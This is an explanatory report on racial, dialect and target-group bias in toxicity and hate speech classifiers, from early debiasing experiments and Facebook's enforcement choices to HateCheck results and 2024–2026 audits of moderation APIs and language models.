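*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* compares several debiasing methods on the same data. The researchers took Founta's collection, removed the spam, and merged "abusive" and "hateful" into "toxic". They then trained the same classifier, RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, in several ways.

For one version, the researchers paired the classifier during training with a simple model that received only the dialect scores. The two made joint predictions, so training pushed the classifier less toward learning anything that dialect alone could predict. They then discarded the simple model. For other versions, they filtered the training tweets down to a third. One filter removed tweets that even simple classifiers could label correctly, since these were likely to contain false cues. Another kept the hardest tweets, those for which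 a classifier in training gave the annotators' label a low probability.

The last repair changed the tweets' labels. The researchers gave GPT-3, an early large language model, four examples and asked it to rewrite each AAE tweet labeled toxic in White-aligned English. If a classifier judged the rewritten tweet harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to harmless. They relabeled 954 of 8,260 tweets, or 12 percent.

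The table shows each version's false positive rate on AAE tweets. It also shows how often each version flagged tweets by people who had reported their race in the survey that Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar describe.

| Repair | AAE false positive rate | African American authors flagged | White authors flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% | 1.74 |
| Paired with a dialect-only model | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% | 1.67 |
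| Random third of the tweets | 16.7% | 13.2% | 8.3% | 1.60 |
| Third left after removing easy tweets | 16.8% | 11.6% | 7.3% | 1.59 |
| Hardest third | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% | 1.84 |
| Changed labels | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% | 1.53 |

Changing the labels did best on both tests, although training on the hardest third came within one percentage point of it on AAE tweets. The two methods differed more clearly in the results by race, where training on the hardest third reduced flags for both groups but raised the ratio between them. Removing easy tweets produced almost the same ratio as removing two thirds at random, so the filter's apparent benefit on that measure may have little to do with how it chose tweets.

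Relabelling left about two thirds of the original 5.4-point difference between African American and white authors. GPT-3 often removed swearing along with the dialect, turning "if you f*** with this" into "if you like this", so some of the improvement may come from tolerance of swearing. Another weakness is that the classifiers that judged the rewritten tweets had learned from Founta's labels. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84 percent on average, which suggests that about one new label in six was wrong.

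The researchers present the experiment as a demonstration and warn against using the method in practice. They point out that GPT-3's training data probably included few varieties of AAE and that the model could add toxic language. They recommend having people write the paired versions and recruiting AAE speakers or experts to label the tweets.

### Why hiding the dialect can fail

One of the tweets that Halevy and colleagues thought annotators had wrongly labelled toxic describes "livin in the ghetto, eating cottage cheese 3 times a day". If the training data includes a tweet like this, the classifier is penalised for correctly treating it as harmless. Hiding the dialect removes one clue to the label but leaves the label unchanged, so training favours any other clue that leads to the same wrong answer, such as the word "ghetto".

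Hiding the dialect from the classifier could work if annotators' mistakes depended only on dialect. Suppose annotators wrongly labeled as toxic 30 of 100 harmless AAE tweets and 5 of 100 White-aligned tweets with the same content. A classifier that could not tell the groups apart would learn that 35 of the 200 tweets, or 17.5 percent, were toxic. With a threshold of 50 percent, it would correctly flag none of them, despite the wrong labels.

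Real tweets are harder to separate because some words that signal AAE also signal abuse. The n-word is the clearest example. A classifier that ignores it will miss racist attacks, while one that uses it must learn from the labels when its use is friendly. Davidson's collection offers almost no correctly labelled examples of friendly use, since annotators labelled 98 percent of its AAE tweets as offensive or hateful, by Halevy's count. Even in Founta's collection, the figure was 84 percent, compared with 26 percent for White-aligned tweets.

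Dialect can also help determine the correct label. In the 2019 labelling experiment, annotators rated AAE tweets as less offensive when they knew the likely dialect. A classifier that has lost information about dialect can't make the same adjustment. The specialist and the relabelling method both use dialect to reconsider a decision, which may be why they reduced false positives without discarding the words that reveal abuse.

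*Challenges in Automated Debiasing* offers some support for prioritizing labels. AAE had a correlation of 0.29 with the label "toxic" in the hardest third of the tweets, compared with 0.35 in the relabelled collection and 0.41 in the original. The relabelled collection nevertheless produced the fairest classifier, which suggests that fairness did not depend only on the strength of this correlation. But the relabelled collection was also three times as large as the hardest third, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

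Wrong labels also make it hard to tell whether a repair has worked. If a repaired classifier correctly does not flag an AAE tweet that was mislabelled as toxic, the test counts this as an error and the F1 score falls. A small drop in F1 is therefore weak evidence that a repair has done harm. Researchers can avoid this problem only by testing on AAE tweets that people familiar with the variety have relabelled. In 2022 Harris and colleagues still described the lack of such a dataset as a gap in the field.

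### An open classifier tested in 2025

Fixes published in research papers don't change the classifiers that websites and researchers have already downloaded. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested one of these, the popular open model toxic-bert. It is a BERT model trained on comments from a public Jigsaw competition, and it gives separate scores for toxicity and five narrower categories. The average toxicity score was 0.279 for AAE tweets and 0.148 for tweets in White-aligned English. Ghimire reports a ratio of 1.8, though these averages give about 1.9. For "identity hate", the averages were 0.046 and 0.005, a ratio of about 9.

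The result depends on how Ghimire chose the texts. Ghimire took 10,000 tweets for each variety from Blodgett's collection of 2013 tweets, using only those that the dialect model had scored above 80 percent for that variety. Nobody checked whether the tweets were harmless, and Ghimire did not match the two groups by subject or amount of swearing. The paper also reports a higher false positive rate for AAE at every threshold between the extremes, but this calculation assumes that all 20,000 tweets were harmless. Ghimire measured a difference in scores, and some of that difference could reflect real differences in what the tweets said.

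At least half of the AAE tweets had toxicity scores close to zero (the median was about 0.05), and a minority with high scores raised the average. Swearing and the n-word probably account for many of the high scores. If the n-word was as common in Ghimire's tweets as in those that Davidson and colleagues studied in 2019, it could explain at most about half of the difference in "identity hate" scores, even if every tweet containing it got the maximum score.

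Ghimire wrote pairs of sentences that would make a fairer test, such as "She is at the library studying" and "She at the library studying". The pairs appear in an online demonstration where visitors can move the threshold and see the decision change, but the published averages don't include them. Ghimire did not test Detoxify, the newer software that toxic-bert's makers now recommend. Resende had included Detoxify models in the 2024 comparison and found them biased against AAE in most settings.

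## Some targets are protected less than others, 2018–2022

In 2019 Facebook's researchers found that the company's software detected insults to white people more aggressively than attacks on any other group. Dwoskin, Tiku and Timberg reported the finding in The Washington Post in November 2021, drawing on internal documents. Facebook's researchers had examined which groups a classifier protects from abuse, while the dialect studies covered whose harmless posts it flags. Academic researchers were soon testing other classifiers for uneven protection.

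### What Facebook's software deleted

Facebook began letting software delete hate speech without human review in mid-2019, according to *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments* (Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly, 2020). The company's rule banned attacks based on characteristics such as race, religion and gender, whichever group they targeted, so it treated "White people are stupid" the same as a racist or antisemitic slur.

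According to an internal document from April 2020, about 90 percent of the hate speech subject to removal expressed contempt or disgust for white people and men, or called them inferior. The period this covers is unclear. In 2019, however, 55 percent of the content users reported as most harmful attacked Black people, Muslims, Jews or LGBTQ people. *Facebook ignored racial bias research employees say*, an NBC News report from July 2020, describes a leaked chart that compared the software's removals with users' reports. Attacks on white people were more prominent among the removals, while attacks on Black, Jewish and transgender people were more prominent among the reports.

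The 90 percent figure doesn't by itself prove that the software missed a larger share of the attacks on minorities. Suppose users write 900 comments insulting men or white people and 100 attacking other groups. Software that finds half of each will delete 450 and 50, so 90 percent of its deletions will concern men and white people. The comparison with user reports is better evidence, but users report what upsets them, which differs from what the rule forbids. Facebook could have settled the question by publishing a false negative rate for each target group, but it published no data on its software's accuracy. Laura Murphy, who led an independent civil rights audit of the company, says Facebook told her that it did not record which groups hate speech attacked.

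The figures Facebook published don't show whether some groups were protected less than others, because they combine all the target groups. Facebook said that in mid-2019 its software found 65 percent of hate speech before users reported it, and that by December 2020 it found 95 percent. These percentages cover only posts that Facebook identified as hate speech, so they leave out any that both the software and users missed.

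Dwoskin and colleagues report several causes. The rule did not distinguish between targets, and the software was better at finding common, milder insults such as "men are pigs" than rarer, more harmful ones. Facebook had also decided not to delete many slurs automatically, because the software could not reliably tell an attack from friendly use within a community. This spared some Black users from losing harmless posts but probably also left racist slurs on the site for longer.

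### What the researchers proposed

The researchers called their project "worst of the worst", or WoW. In 2019 they asked more than 10,000 users to rate 75 examples of hate speech. Of the ten that users considered most harmful, five attacked Black people, two attacked LGBTQ people, and three were violent comments about women, Mexicans and white people. The researchers expected objections from leaders anxious not to offend conservatives, so they also visited white conservatives in Southern states, who held similar views.

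In December 2019 the team proposed that the software automatically delete hate speech against only five groups: Black people, Jews, Muslims, LGBTQ people and people of more than one race. The software would still delete direct threats against anyone, and users could still report other attacks to human moderators. The team hoped to add more groups once it had retrained the software.

Joel Kaplan, the vice president for global public policy, and other leaders rejected most of the plan in February 2020. They objected that it protected too few groups, because the software would have stopped deleting comments that attacked women or Mexicans. A document prepared for Kaplan also warned of resistance from "conservative partners", some of whom saw hate towards trans people as an expression of opinion.

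The leaders did accept one part, and engineers stopped the software from automatically deleting contemptuous comments about white people, men and Americans. This reduced deletions by about 10,000 a day. Such comments still broke the rule, and users could still report them.

Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the full plan would have meant fewer automatic removals of hate speech, such as claims that women are inferior and expressions of contempt for multiracial people. The first example fits the Post's account, but the second is puzzling because multiracial people were among the five groups the plan prioritised. Stone also said that Facebook had banned white nationalist groups and some racial stereotypes, and had reduced hate speech to 0.03 percent of content. That percentage doesn't show which groups the remaining hate speech attacked.

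### Equal treatment or enforcement by harm

Supporters of equal treatment can point out that any other rule requires someone to rank the groups. Facebook applied one set of standards to billions of people, and a group that holds power in one country may be a vulnerable minority in another. A spokeswoman told NBC News that the company found it very hard to work out which groups are privileged and which are marginalised across the world. Equal treatment is also easier to predict, since anyone who knows that "women are scum" breaks the rule can work out that "men are scum" does too. And a company that ranks groups takes sides in political arguments about who is oppressed, so it may lose the trust of users who disagree.

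Facebook had already considered a proposal to protect women from all hate speech but men only from explicit calls for violence. In a Vanity Fair article quoted in Butterflies and Wheels' *A much-debated topic in Menlo Park*, Monika Bickert, who led the company's policy team, replied that there are more than two genders, so the policy would end up protecting everybody except men.

Exempting attacks on a powerful group can also leave its weaker members unprotected. In *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022) looked for the words most typical of hate speech against different groups. For white people, these included "redneck" and "trash", which mainly insult the poor, and a slur for white women who have relationships with Black men.

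Supporters of harm-based enforcement reply that similar words can do very different amounts of damage. An insult that recalls a history of violence against a group may also work as a threat. Facebook's own research showed that users see a difference. Facebook (2019) noted in slides for a policy meeting that users consider "boys are gross" less severe than "the trans community is gross", although both broke its rule. According to NBC News, Americans on both sides of politics were more upset by attacks on Black and Hispanic people than by similarly worded attacks on white people and men.

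Equal treatment can also silence people who describe discrimination, because they often have to criticise white people or men to do so. Lace Watkins, who ran an anti-racist Facebook page with 10,000 members, learned to avoid the word "white" when discussing racism because the software often removed such posts. *Men Are Scum* (Nurik, 2019) uses interviews with people in the movement of that name to describe the experiences of women whom Facebook had censored.

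A rule that ignores which group is under attack is still not neutral, because someone has to choose the protected characteristics. The Daily Beast's *Facebook Censor Rules Don’t Protect ‘Subset’ Groups From Hate Speech* reports that in 2017 the news organisation ProPublica found that Facebook's rules protected "white men" but not "black children". Race and sex were protected characteristics, but age was not. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy now protects age when an attack combines it with another protected characteristic. It still defines hateful conduct by characteristics such as race, without distinguishing between races.

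A company can address much of both arguments by keeping one rule for everyone and varying only what its software deletes automatically, which is roughly what Facebook did in 2020. Automatic deletion leaves no room for human judgement, so there is a good case for reserving it for the worst attacks. The two sides would still disagree about whether an attack's severity rating should depend on its target. A scale based only on the type of attack would rank a threat above an insult for every group, and would cover the violent comment about white people that users placed among the ten worst. Facebook's scores also depended on the target, giving "Gay people are disgusting" a higher priority than "Men are pigs".

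### A disputed rule and a faulty detector

When Facebook's software deleted "men are pigs", it applied the equal-treatment rule correctly. Someone who objects to that deletion wants a different rule, and a more accurate classifier would only delete more such comments. But if software deletes "white people are stupid" and leaves up the same sentence about Black people, it breaks the equal-treatment rule and also fails to protect the people who face more harm. Supporters of equal treatment and those who want more protection for the people most at risk both have reason to want that fixed.

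The change that Facebook's leaders accepted dealt only with the first problem. It made the software delete fewer of the milder insults, but did not by itself help the software find more attacks on Black people, Muslims or Jews.

Researchers can isolate faults in a detector by testing it on identical attacks against different groups. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) did this as part of a large functional test, a set of short texts each written to check one ability.

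### How HateCheck works

Röttger's team reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. They used the results to list 59 abilities that a classifier might need, then kept 29 that they could test with short English texts whose correct label was clear. They left out humour, for example, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful.

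Eighteen of the 29 tests consist of hateful texts, including derogatory statements, threats, slurs, swearing, hate phrased as a question or an opinion, and hate with altered spelling. The other eleven consist of harmless texts that resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants", a reclaimed slur, a complaint about cauliflower, or a reply that quotes an insult to condemn it.

The researchers produced most of the texts from templates, such as "I hate [group]", which they filled in for women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Ten trained annotators then checked the 3,901 texts, with five people judging each. The researchers dropped 22 texts on which fewer than four of the five agreed with the intended label, along with every other text from the same templates. This left 3,728 texts, 2,563 hateful and 1,165 harmless.

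They tested four classifiers. Two were BERT models, one trained on Davidson's 2017 tweets and the other on Founta's. For both, the researchers merged all labels other than "hateful" into "not hateful". The third was Perspective's score for "identity attack", with a threshold of 0.5. The fourth was SiftNinja, a moderation API from the company Two Hat. The table shows the percentage of texts that each classifier labelled correctly.

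| Texts | BERT, Davidson | BERT, Founta | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful texts | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| All harmless texts | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |
| Hate expressed with a slur | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Harmless reclaimed slurs | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Harmless swearing | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
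| Counter-speech that refers to hate | 29.1 | 29.8 | 18.4 | 79.4 |
| Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |

Perspective caught the largest share of the hateful texts, but it also flagged more than half of the harmless ones. SiftNinja missed 91 percent of the hateful texts, and it was right about most of the harmless ones mainly because it flagged so little.

### Results for the seven target groups

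The researchers used the same 421 texts for each group, changing only the group's name. The table again shows the percentage that each classifier labelled correctly.

| Group | BERT, Davidson | BERT, Founta | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 34.9 | 52.3 | 80.5 | 23.0 |
| Trans people | 69.1 | 69.4 | 80.8 | 26.4 |
| Gay people | 73.9 | 74.3 | 80.8 | 25.9 |
| Black people | 69.8 | 72.2 | 80.5 | 26.6 |
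| Disabled people | 71.0 | 37.1 | 79.8 | 23.0 |
| Muslims | 72.2 | 73.6 | 79.6 | 27.6 |
| Immigrants | 70.5 | 58.9 | 80.5 | 25.9 |

The classifier trained on Davidson's tweets misclassified 65 percent of the 421 texts about women, more than twice the rate for any other group. Some of these texts are harmless, so the share of attacks on women that it missed may differ. But the sizes of the 29 tests imply that at most about 109 of the texts were harmless. Even if the classifier got all of those wrong, it must have missed more than half of the attacks on women. By the same reasoning, it missed at most 42 percent of the attacks on any other group.

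The likely explanation is that Davidson's annotators tended to treat sexist words as merely offensive, which counted as "not hateful" in this test. The classifier may also have caught attacks on other groups partly because it reacted to their names, a bias that Jigsaw's researchers found in sentences such as "I am a gay man". The classifier wrongly flagged 79 percent of neutral sentences such as "I live with two [group]".

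Perspective's accuracy was nearly the same for all seven groups, which shows that a classifier can protect them about equally when the attacks have the same wording. SiftNinja's results were almost as even, but only because it protected every group badly. A small gap between groups therefore indicates good protection only if the miss rate is also low.

### Reclaimed slurs, counter-speech and altered spelling

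All four classifiers labelled most reclaimed slurs as hateful, getting only 18.5 to 39.5 percent right. People from the relevant communities had confirmed that these uses were realistic, but there were only 81 texts, and results varied greatly by word. The classifier trained on Davidson's tweets correctly labelled 89.5 percent of the friendly uses of the n-word with the "-a" ending as non-hateful, while the other three got none right. Davidson's annotators had called many tweets containing the word offensive, and Röttger's team counted offensive tweets as non-hateful, which may have helped this classifier. It labelled every friendly use of three slurs for gay people as hateful.

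Perspective and the two BERT models could tell harmless from hateful swearing much more reliably, though SiftNinja missed nearly all of the hateful swearing. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* suggests that training data contains many examples of harmless swearing but few of slurs used in solidarity. This would explain why the mistakes affect the communities that reclaim slurs.

The people Röttger's team interviewed mentioned the wrongful removal of counter-speech, meaning replies that oppose hate, more often than any other problem. Perspective correctly accepted only 16 percent of texts that quoted hate to condemn it, such as "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful". The two BERT models correctly accepted 27 and 33 percent. A site that relied on these classifiers could miss some attacks on a target group and also delete replies that defended the group.

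Five of the tests used altered spelling. The table shows how often each classifier still recognised the text as hateful.

| Alteration | BERT, Davidson | BERT, Founta | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped letters | 69.9 | 58.6 | 88.7 | 11.3 |
| Missing letters | 59.3 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 0.0 |
| Missing spaces between words | 68.1 | 51.1 | 80.1 | 13.5 |
| Added spaces within words | 43.9 | 37.6 | 74.0 | 22.5 |
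| Characters substituted for letters | 48.0 | 43.9 | 68.2 | 16.2 |

The two BERT models recognised about 90 percent of plainly worded expressions of hatred, and Perspective recognised 99 percent. Perspective handled the altered texts much better than the BERT models did, but still missed between a ninth and a third of them. The researchers wrote these texts in advance, so the results don't show how the classifiers would perform against someone who kept changing a post until it got through.

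### What HateCheck leaves out

HateCheck has no texts attacking white people or men, so it can't test for the imbalance that Facebook's researchers reported. It also omits Jews and people of more than one race, two of the five groups that those researchers wanted to protect first. Other omitted groups include Asian people, Latino people, Christians and older people. HateCheck also doesn't cover attacks that combine characteristics, such as the abuse, racist and sexist at once, that one interviewee, a Black woman, described receiving.

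The templates make the comparison between groups fair but the attacks generic. "[Group] are scum" can be aimed at any target, whereas much real abuse depends on a stereotype about one group. Perspective's even results therefore don't show that it was equally good at recognising misogynistic and anti-Muslim stereotypes. Röttger and colleagues warn that passing a test shows only the absence of one weakness, and they recommend using HateCheck alongside tests on real posts.

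Researchers later ran HateCheck on large language models. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended it to ten more languages but left out reclaimed slurs, because most of those languages had no direct equivalents.

### Why learning about one target may not help another

Röttger's two BERT models had the same design but were trained on different tweets. One correctly labelled 71 percent of the texts about disabled people and the other only 37 percent, so the training data must explain much of the difference. A dataset may contain few attacks on a group, or its annotators may have labelled them differently. Real attacks also vary in their vocabulary.

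Yoder and colleagues tested whether a classifier trained on attacks against one group can detect attacks against another. They combined four datasets whose annotators had recorded the target of each hateful text, and built a collection for each of ten groups. In every collection, 30 percent of the texts were hateful. They trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on each collection and tested it on all ten. A classifier trained on antisemitic texts had an F1 of 80 percent on other antisemitic texts, but 14 percent on texts about women.

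The results were better when both groups belonged to the same broad category. The researchers repeated the experiment with whole categories. The table shows F1 in percent.

| Trained on attacks based on | Tested on gender or sexuality | Tested on race or ethnicity | Tested on religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender or sexuality | 70.9 | 48.1 | 48.4 |
| Race or ethnicity | 41.8 | 76.6 | 73.7 |
| Religion | 30.2 | 56.3 | 78.5 |

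Race and religion probably overlap because attackers often confuse them, for instance by treating "Muslim" and "Arab" as synonyms. The researchers also put texts that fitted two categories into both collections, which may have raised some of the scores. But the drop in scores between religion and gender is too large for such details to explain.

Differences in vocabulary help explain this. The most typical words included "oven" and "gas" in antisemitic texts, "terrorist" and "bomb" in texts against Muslims and Arabs, and "bathroom" in texts against LGBTQ people. These words are harmless in most contexts. A classifier trained mainly on racist texts would probably not learn to treat "bathroom" as a possible sign of hate.

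More training examples don't always mean better protection. The classifier for women was trained on more than five times as many texts as the one for Jews, yet it had a lower F1 on its own group, 70 percent compared with 80. Scores were still lowest for men and Christians, the two groups with the fewest texts. Developers therefore need to check each group's results as well as count its examples.

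Some theorists argue that hate speech against powerful groups is a fundamentally different kind of speech, an idea related to the dispute at Facebook. If the language of these attacks were also very different, removing them from the training data should make a classifier better at recognising other hate speech. Yoder and colleagues tested this by removing attacks on dominant groups, such as white people, men and Christians, from seven datasets. Results improved significantly for two. But removing attacks on other groups that were targeted about as often also improved results for two datasets, and worsened them for a third.

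The experiment gives no reason to think that attacks on white people or men confuse a classifier. It also doesn't show that these attacks do as much harm as others, since harm depends on history and power as well as on wording. If a company wants its software to treat attacks according to how much harm they do, someone has to supply the ranking, because the company can't expect the software to learn it from the language alone.

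### Annotators' stereotypes about the targets

Annotators' opinions of a group might also affect how well a classifier protects it. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023) asked 857 American adults to rate the warmth and competence of a typical member of each of eight groups, including women, Muslims, Jews, immigrants and African Americans. The participants then judged whether 56 posts from the social network Gab, seven about each group, were hate speech.

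People who rated a group as more competent labelled more of the posts about it as hateful. Each extra point on the eight-point scale went with 3 percent more hate labels, while ratings of its warmth made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that people are quicker to defend groups they respect. The effect is small, since even the difference between the lowest and highest ratings would correspond to only about 23 percent more hate labels. It might be smaller still for typical posts, because the researchers chose posts that earlier annotators had disagreed about.

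The pattern reversed in a set of 27,665 Gab posts labelled by trained annotators. The researchers measured stereotypes by how closely each group's name was associated with words for competence in a large body of text. Posts about groups less closely associated with competence were more likely to be labelled hateful. The annotators, who were mostly young, educated and liberal, may have been more alert to attacks on these groups. Gab's users may also have attacked these groups more often.

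Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues then trained three types of classifier on these labels. All three wrongly flagged more harmless posts about groups stereotyped in language as cold and incompetent. The results for missed hate speech were inconsistent, since BERT and a simpler word-based model missed more attacks on groups stereotyped as incompetent, while RoBERTa missed more attacks on groups stereotyped as competent. The study therefore links stereotypes to wrongful flagging, but offers much weaker evidence that they explain missed attacks.

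## Language models as moderators: dialect and target groups, 2023–2026

Large language models might treat dialects and target groups more evenly than the classifiers researchers tested up to 2022, because they learn from far more text and operators can tell them in writing which groups a rule protects. On simple test sentences, recent models make far fewer errors than those older classifiers. But some still miss more attacks on women than on other groups, and reclaimed slurs still cause false positives. The evidence on AAE is mostly indirect, because the audits that compare target groups rarely include it.

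### What commercial services flag and miss

For an audit published in 2025, Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five moderation APIs between March and August 2024: Perspective and services from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Not all of these are large language models; Amazon's, for example, uses versions of BERT. Most of the companies disclose little about how their services work.

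The team used four collections of texts, each roughly half hateful. The table covers the three written by people. Civil Comments contains long comments, HateXplain contains short and mostly explicit posts, and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) contains texts that often imply a stereotype without stating it. Each cell gives the false positive rate, then the false negative rate, in percent.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC |
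|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5 / 8.1 | 44.2 / 20.0 | 12.9 / 25.1 |
| Google | 58.4 / 1.8 | 76.8 / 4.0 | 50.3 / 22.4 |
| Microsoft | 20.4 / 28.1 | 61.2 / 10.3 | 32.0 / 42.0 |
| OpenAI | 17.1 / 25.6 | 41.1 / 8.9 | 9.0 / 53.4 |
| Perspective | 3.3 / 20.9 | 42.3 / 20.6 | 21.8 / 55.0 |

The results depend as much on the texts as on the service. OpenAI's service missed 9 percent of the hateful posts in HateXplain but 53 percent of those in SBIC. Perspective did well on Civil Comments, which its maker, Jigsaw, had published, and much worse on the other two datasets. All five services wrongly flagged more than 40 percent of the harmless posts in HateXplain. Among the HateXplain sentences that the team selected because they name a marginalised group, 85 percent are hateful, so a program that flagged every sentence naming such a group would be right about most of them but would wrongly flag all the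 harmless ones.

Hartmann's team compared groups using the pinned AUC, the measure in which Jigsaw's researchers had found a flaw. The team reduced the problem by balancing hateful and harmless texts within each group. On Civil Comments, four of the five services did worst on texts about Black and LGBTQ people. OpenAI's service had a pinned AUC of 0.72 for LGBTQ people and 0.73 for Black people, compared with 0.87 for Latino people. On HateXplain, however, it did better on texts about LGBTQ people than on texts about any other group. A single collection therefore can't establish which groups a service protects worst.

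Google's service shows how good protection against hate speech can also silence ordinary discussion. The team gave it 400 texts about Jews from ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection. Half of the texts were harmless, but the service flagged 385 of the 400, including at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

### The same sentence about different groups

People say different things about different groups, so these comparisons can't show whether a group's name itself changes the decision. Hartmann and colleagues therefore ran an identity-swap test. They took sentences that named a marginalised group, replaced the name with that of a dominant group, and calculated:

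Difference = score with the dominant group's name − score with the marginalised group's name

The team made about 25,700 pairs from templates that Dixon and colleagues wrote in 2017, and another 9,200 from HateXplain. Most marginalised groups' names raised the scores of harmless sentences, which appears as a negative difference in the results. The average difference for "gay" was −0.24, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with −0.05 for the broader label LGBTQ. Commercial services still had this problem seven years after Jigsaw's researchers explained why "I am a gay man" scored as toxic.

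Names for Latino and Asian people had little effect on the score, and those for Latino people often lowered it. This makes harmless posts less likely to be flagged but attacks easier to miss. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few attacks on these groups.

Of the five services audited, OpenAI's changed its scores the least. David Rozado had criticised the service in a 2023 post, *The Unequal Treatment of Demographic Groups by ChatGPT/OpenAI Content Moderation System*. The later audit doesn't settle that criticism, because the most even of five services can still treat some groups unequally. The audit also compared only marginalised groups with dominant ones and left out groups defined by politics.

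In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested a much wider range of targets. They combined hostile phrases with the names of 125 groups, sometimes adding a call to harm or exclude them, which produced 7,668 hateful sentences per group. The groups included religions and races but also "woke people", anti-vaxxers and people with different levels of education. Seven systems scored the sentences: Perspective, moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, and four general language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3). The researchers gave the language models no definition of hate speech, to see which definition the models would apply by default.

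The systems' scores differed widely. Average scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.97 for sentences attacking Christians and from 0.42 to 0.94 for those attacking "woke people". Averaged across systems, attacks based on sexual orientation scored 0.82, attacks based on race 0.79, and attacks based on education 0.56. The lower score for education may not be a fault, since most hate speech rules don't cover attacks on people's level of education.

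The scores are also hard to compare between systems, because one system may flag a sentence it scores at 0.5 while another does not. Fasching and Lelkes therefore found the score at which each system switched from "not hateful" to "hateful". OpenAI's moderation service switched at about 0.40 and Mistral's at 0.63, whatever the group. The general language models had no fixed switching point. Mistral Large classified sentences about Christians as hateful from a score of about 0.4, but sentences about Asians only from about 0.5.

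A lower switching point for a group doesn't necessarily mean better protection, because the model may also give attacks on that group lower scores. The final decisions matter most to users, but the published averages give little information about how often these differed between groups. The study's clearest finding is that a site can change which groups it protects by changing its supplier, even if its written rules stay the same.

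### Why some models miss attacks on women

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, compared final decisions. In September 2026 they tested four language models from Chinese companies on HateCheck, the functional test by Röttger and colleagues. They asked each model to label every text "hateful" or "non-hateful", state its confidence and give a brief reason.

All four did well overall. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful texts and the share of harmless texts that a model labels correctly, was between 95 and 97 percent. Wang and Song then looked only at the 421 templates that HateCheck fills in with the names of all seven of its target groups. Of these, 325 are hateful and 96 harmless. For each group they calculated the excess error:

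Excess error for group g = (1 / number of templates) × Σ [e(t, g) − (1/6) × Σ e(t, h)]

Here e(t, g) is 1 if the model mislabels template t when it names group g, and 0 if the model is right. The inner sum runs over the other six groups, h, and the outer sum over all the templates. Suppose a model misses a hateful template when it names women or immigrants but catches it for the other five groups. That template contributes 1 − 1/6, or 0.83, to the sum for women. A template that the model misses for every group contributes 1 − 1, or zero, so it doesn't affect the result.

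The table gives the excess error on hateful templates in percentage points.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Excess misses, women | Excess misses, immigrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 95.9% | 8.3 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 96.6% | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 96.5% | 1.6 | −0.2 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 95.3% | 0.6 | −0.2 |

The gap for women is statistically significant for every model except MiniMax, and the gap for immigrants is significant only for Hy4. Hy4 missed 32 of the 325 attacks on women, or about 10 percent. Its 8.3-point gap implies that it missed about 1.5 percent of the same attacks on other groups. DeepSeek had the highest balanced accuracy but the second-largest gap, so a good overall score does not guarantee equal protection.

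Wang and Song describe this as the persistence of a failure first reported in older classifiers, but it is much smaller in the new models. The BERT classifier trained on Davidson's tweets missed more than half of HateCheck's attacks on women. This comparison may somewhat overstate the improvement, because HateCheck has been public for years and the new models may have learned from its sentences.

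The models' stated reasons suggest how the remaining errors arise. Hy4 labelled "I really can't stand women like you" as harmless, calling it "personal dislike toward a specific individual based on gender". When the sentence named trans people instead, Hy4 labelled it hateful, calling it "strong aversion toward transgender individuals as a group". Wang and Song used a program to find such contrasts in the models' reasons. They counted a template if the model denied that an attack on women targeted a group, or treated it as personal, but cited a protected group for at least one correctly labelled version of the same template. They found this contrast in 22 of 30 missed templates for Hy4, 9 of 16 for DeepSeek and 4 of 6 for GLM.

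A model's explanation may not describe what produced its decision, and Wang and Song don't assume that it does. Another of their results gives a reason to doubt the explanations. All four models wrongly labelled some abuse of individuals as hate speech, such as "You are human garbage" and "She should be killed". HateCheck doesn't count these sentences as hate speech because they don't attack a protected group, and a model that consistently exempted personal attacks would not have flagged them.

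Some swaps may also change more than the target group. GLM and DeepSeek both labelled "I really am just going to murder that woman" as not hateful. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to someone, whereas "that trans person" draws attention to the group, so a careful human reader might also judge the two threats differently. This can't explain every error, because Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which is about women in general.

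Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt. Hy4's excess for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, while GLM's barely changed. Neither of the larger falls was statistically significant, so the definition may have helped a little, but it did not close the gap.

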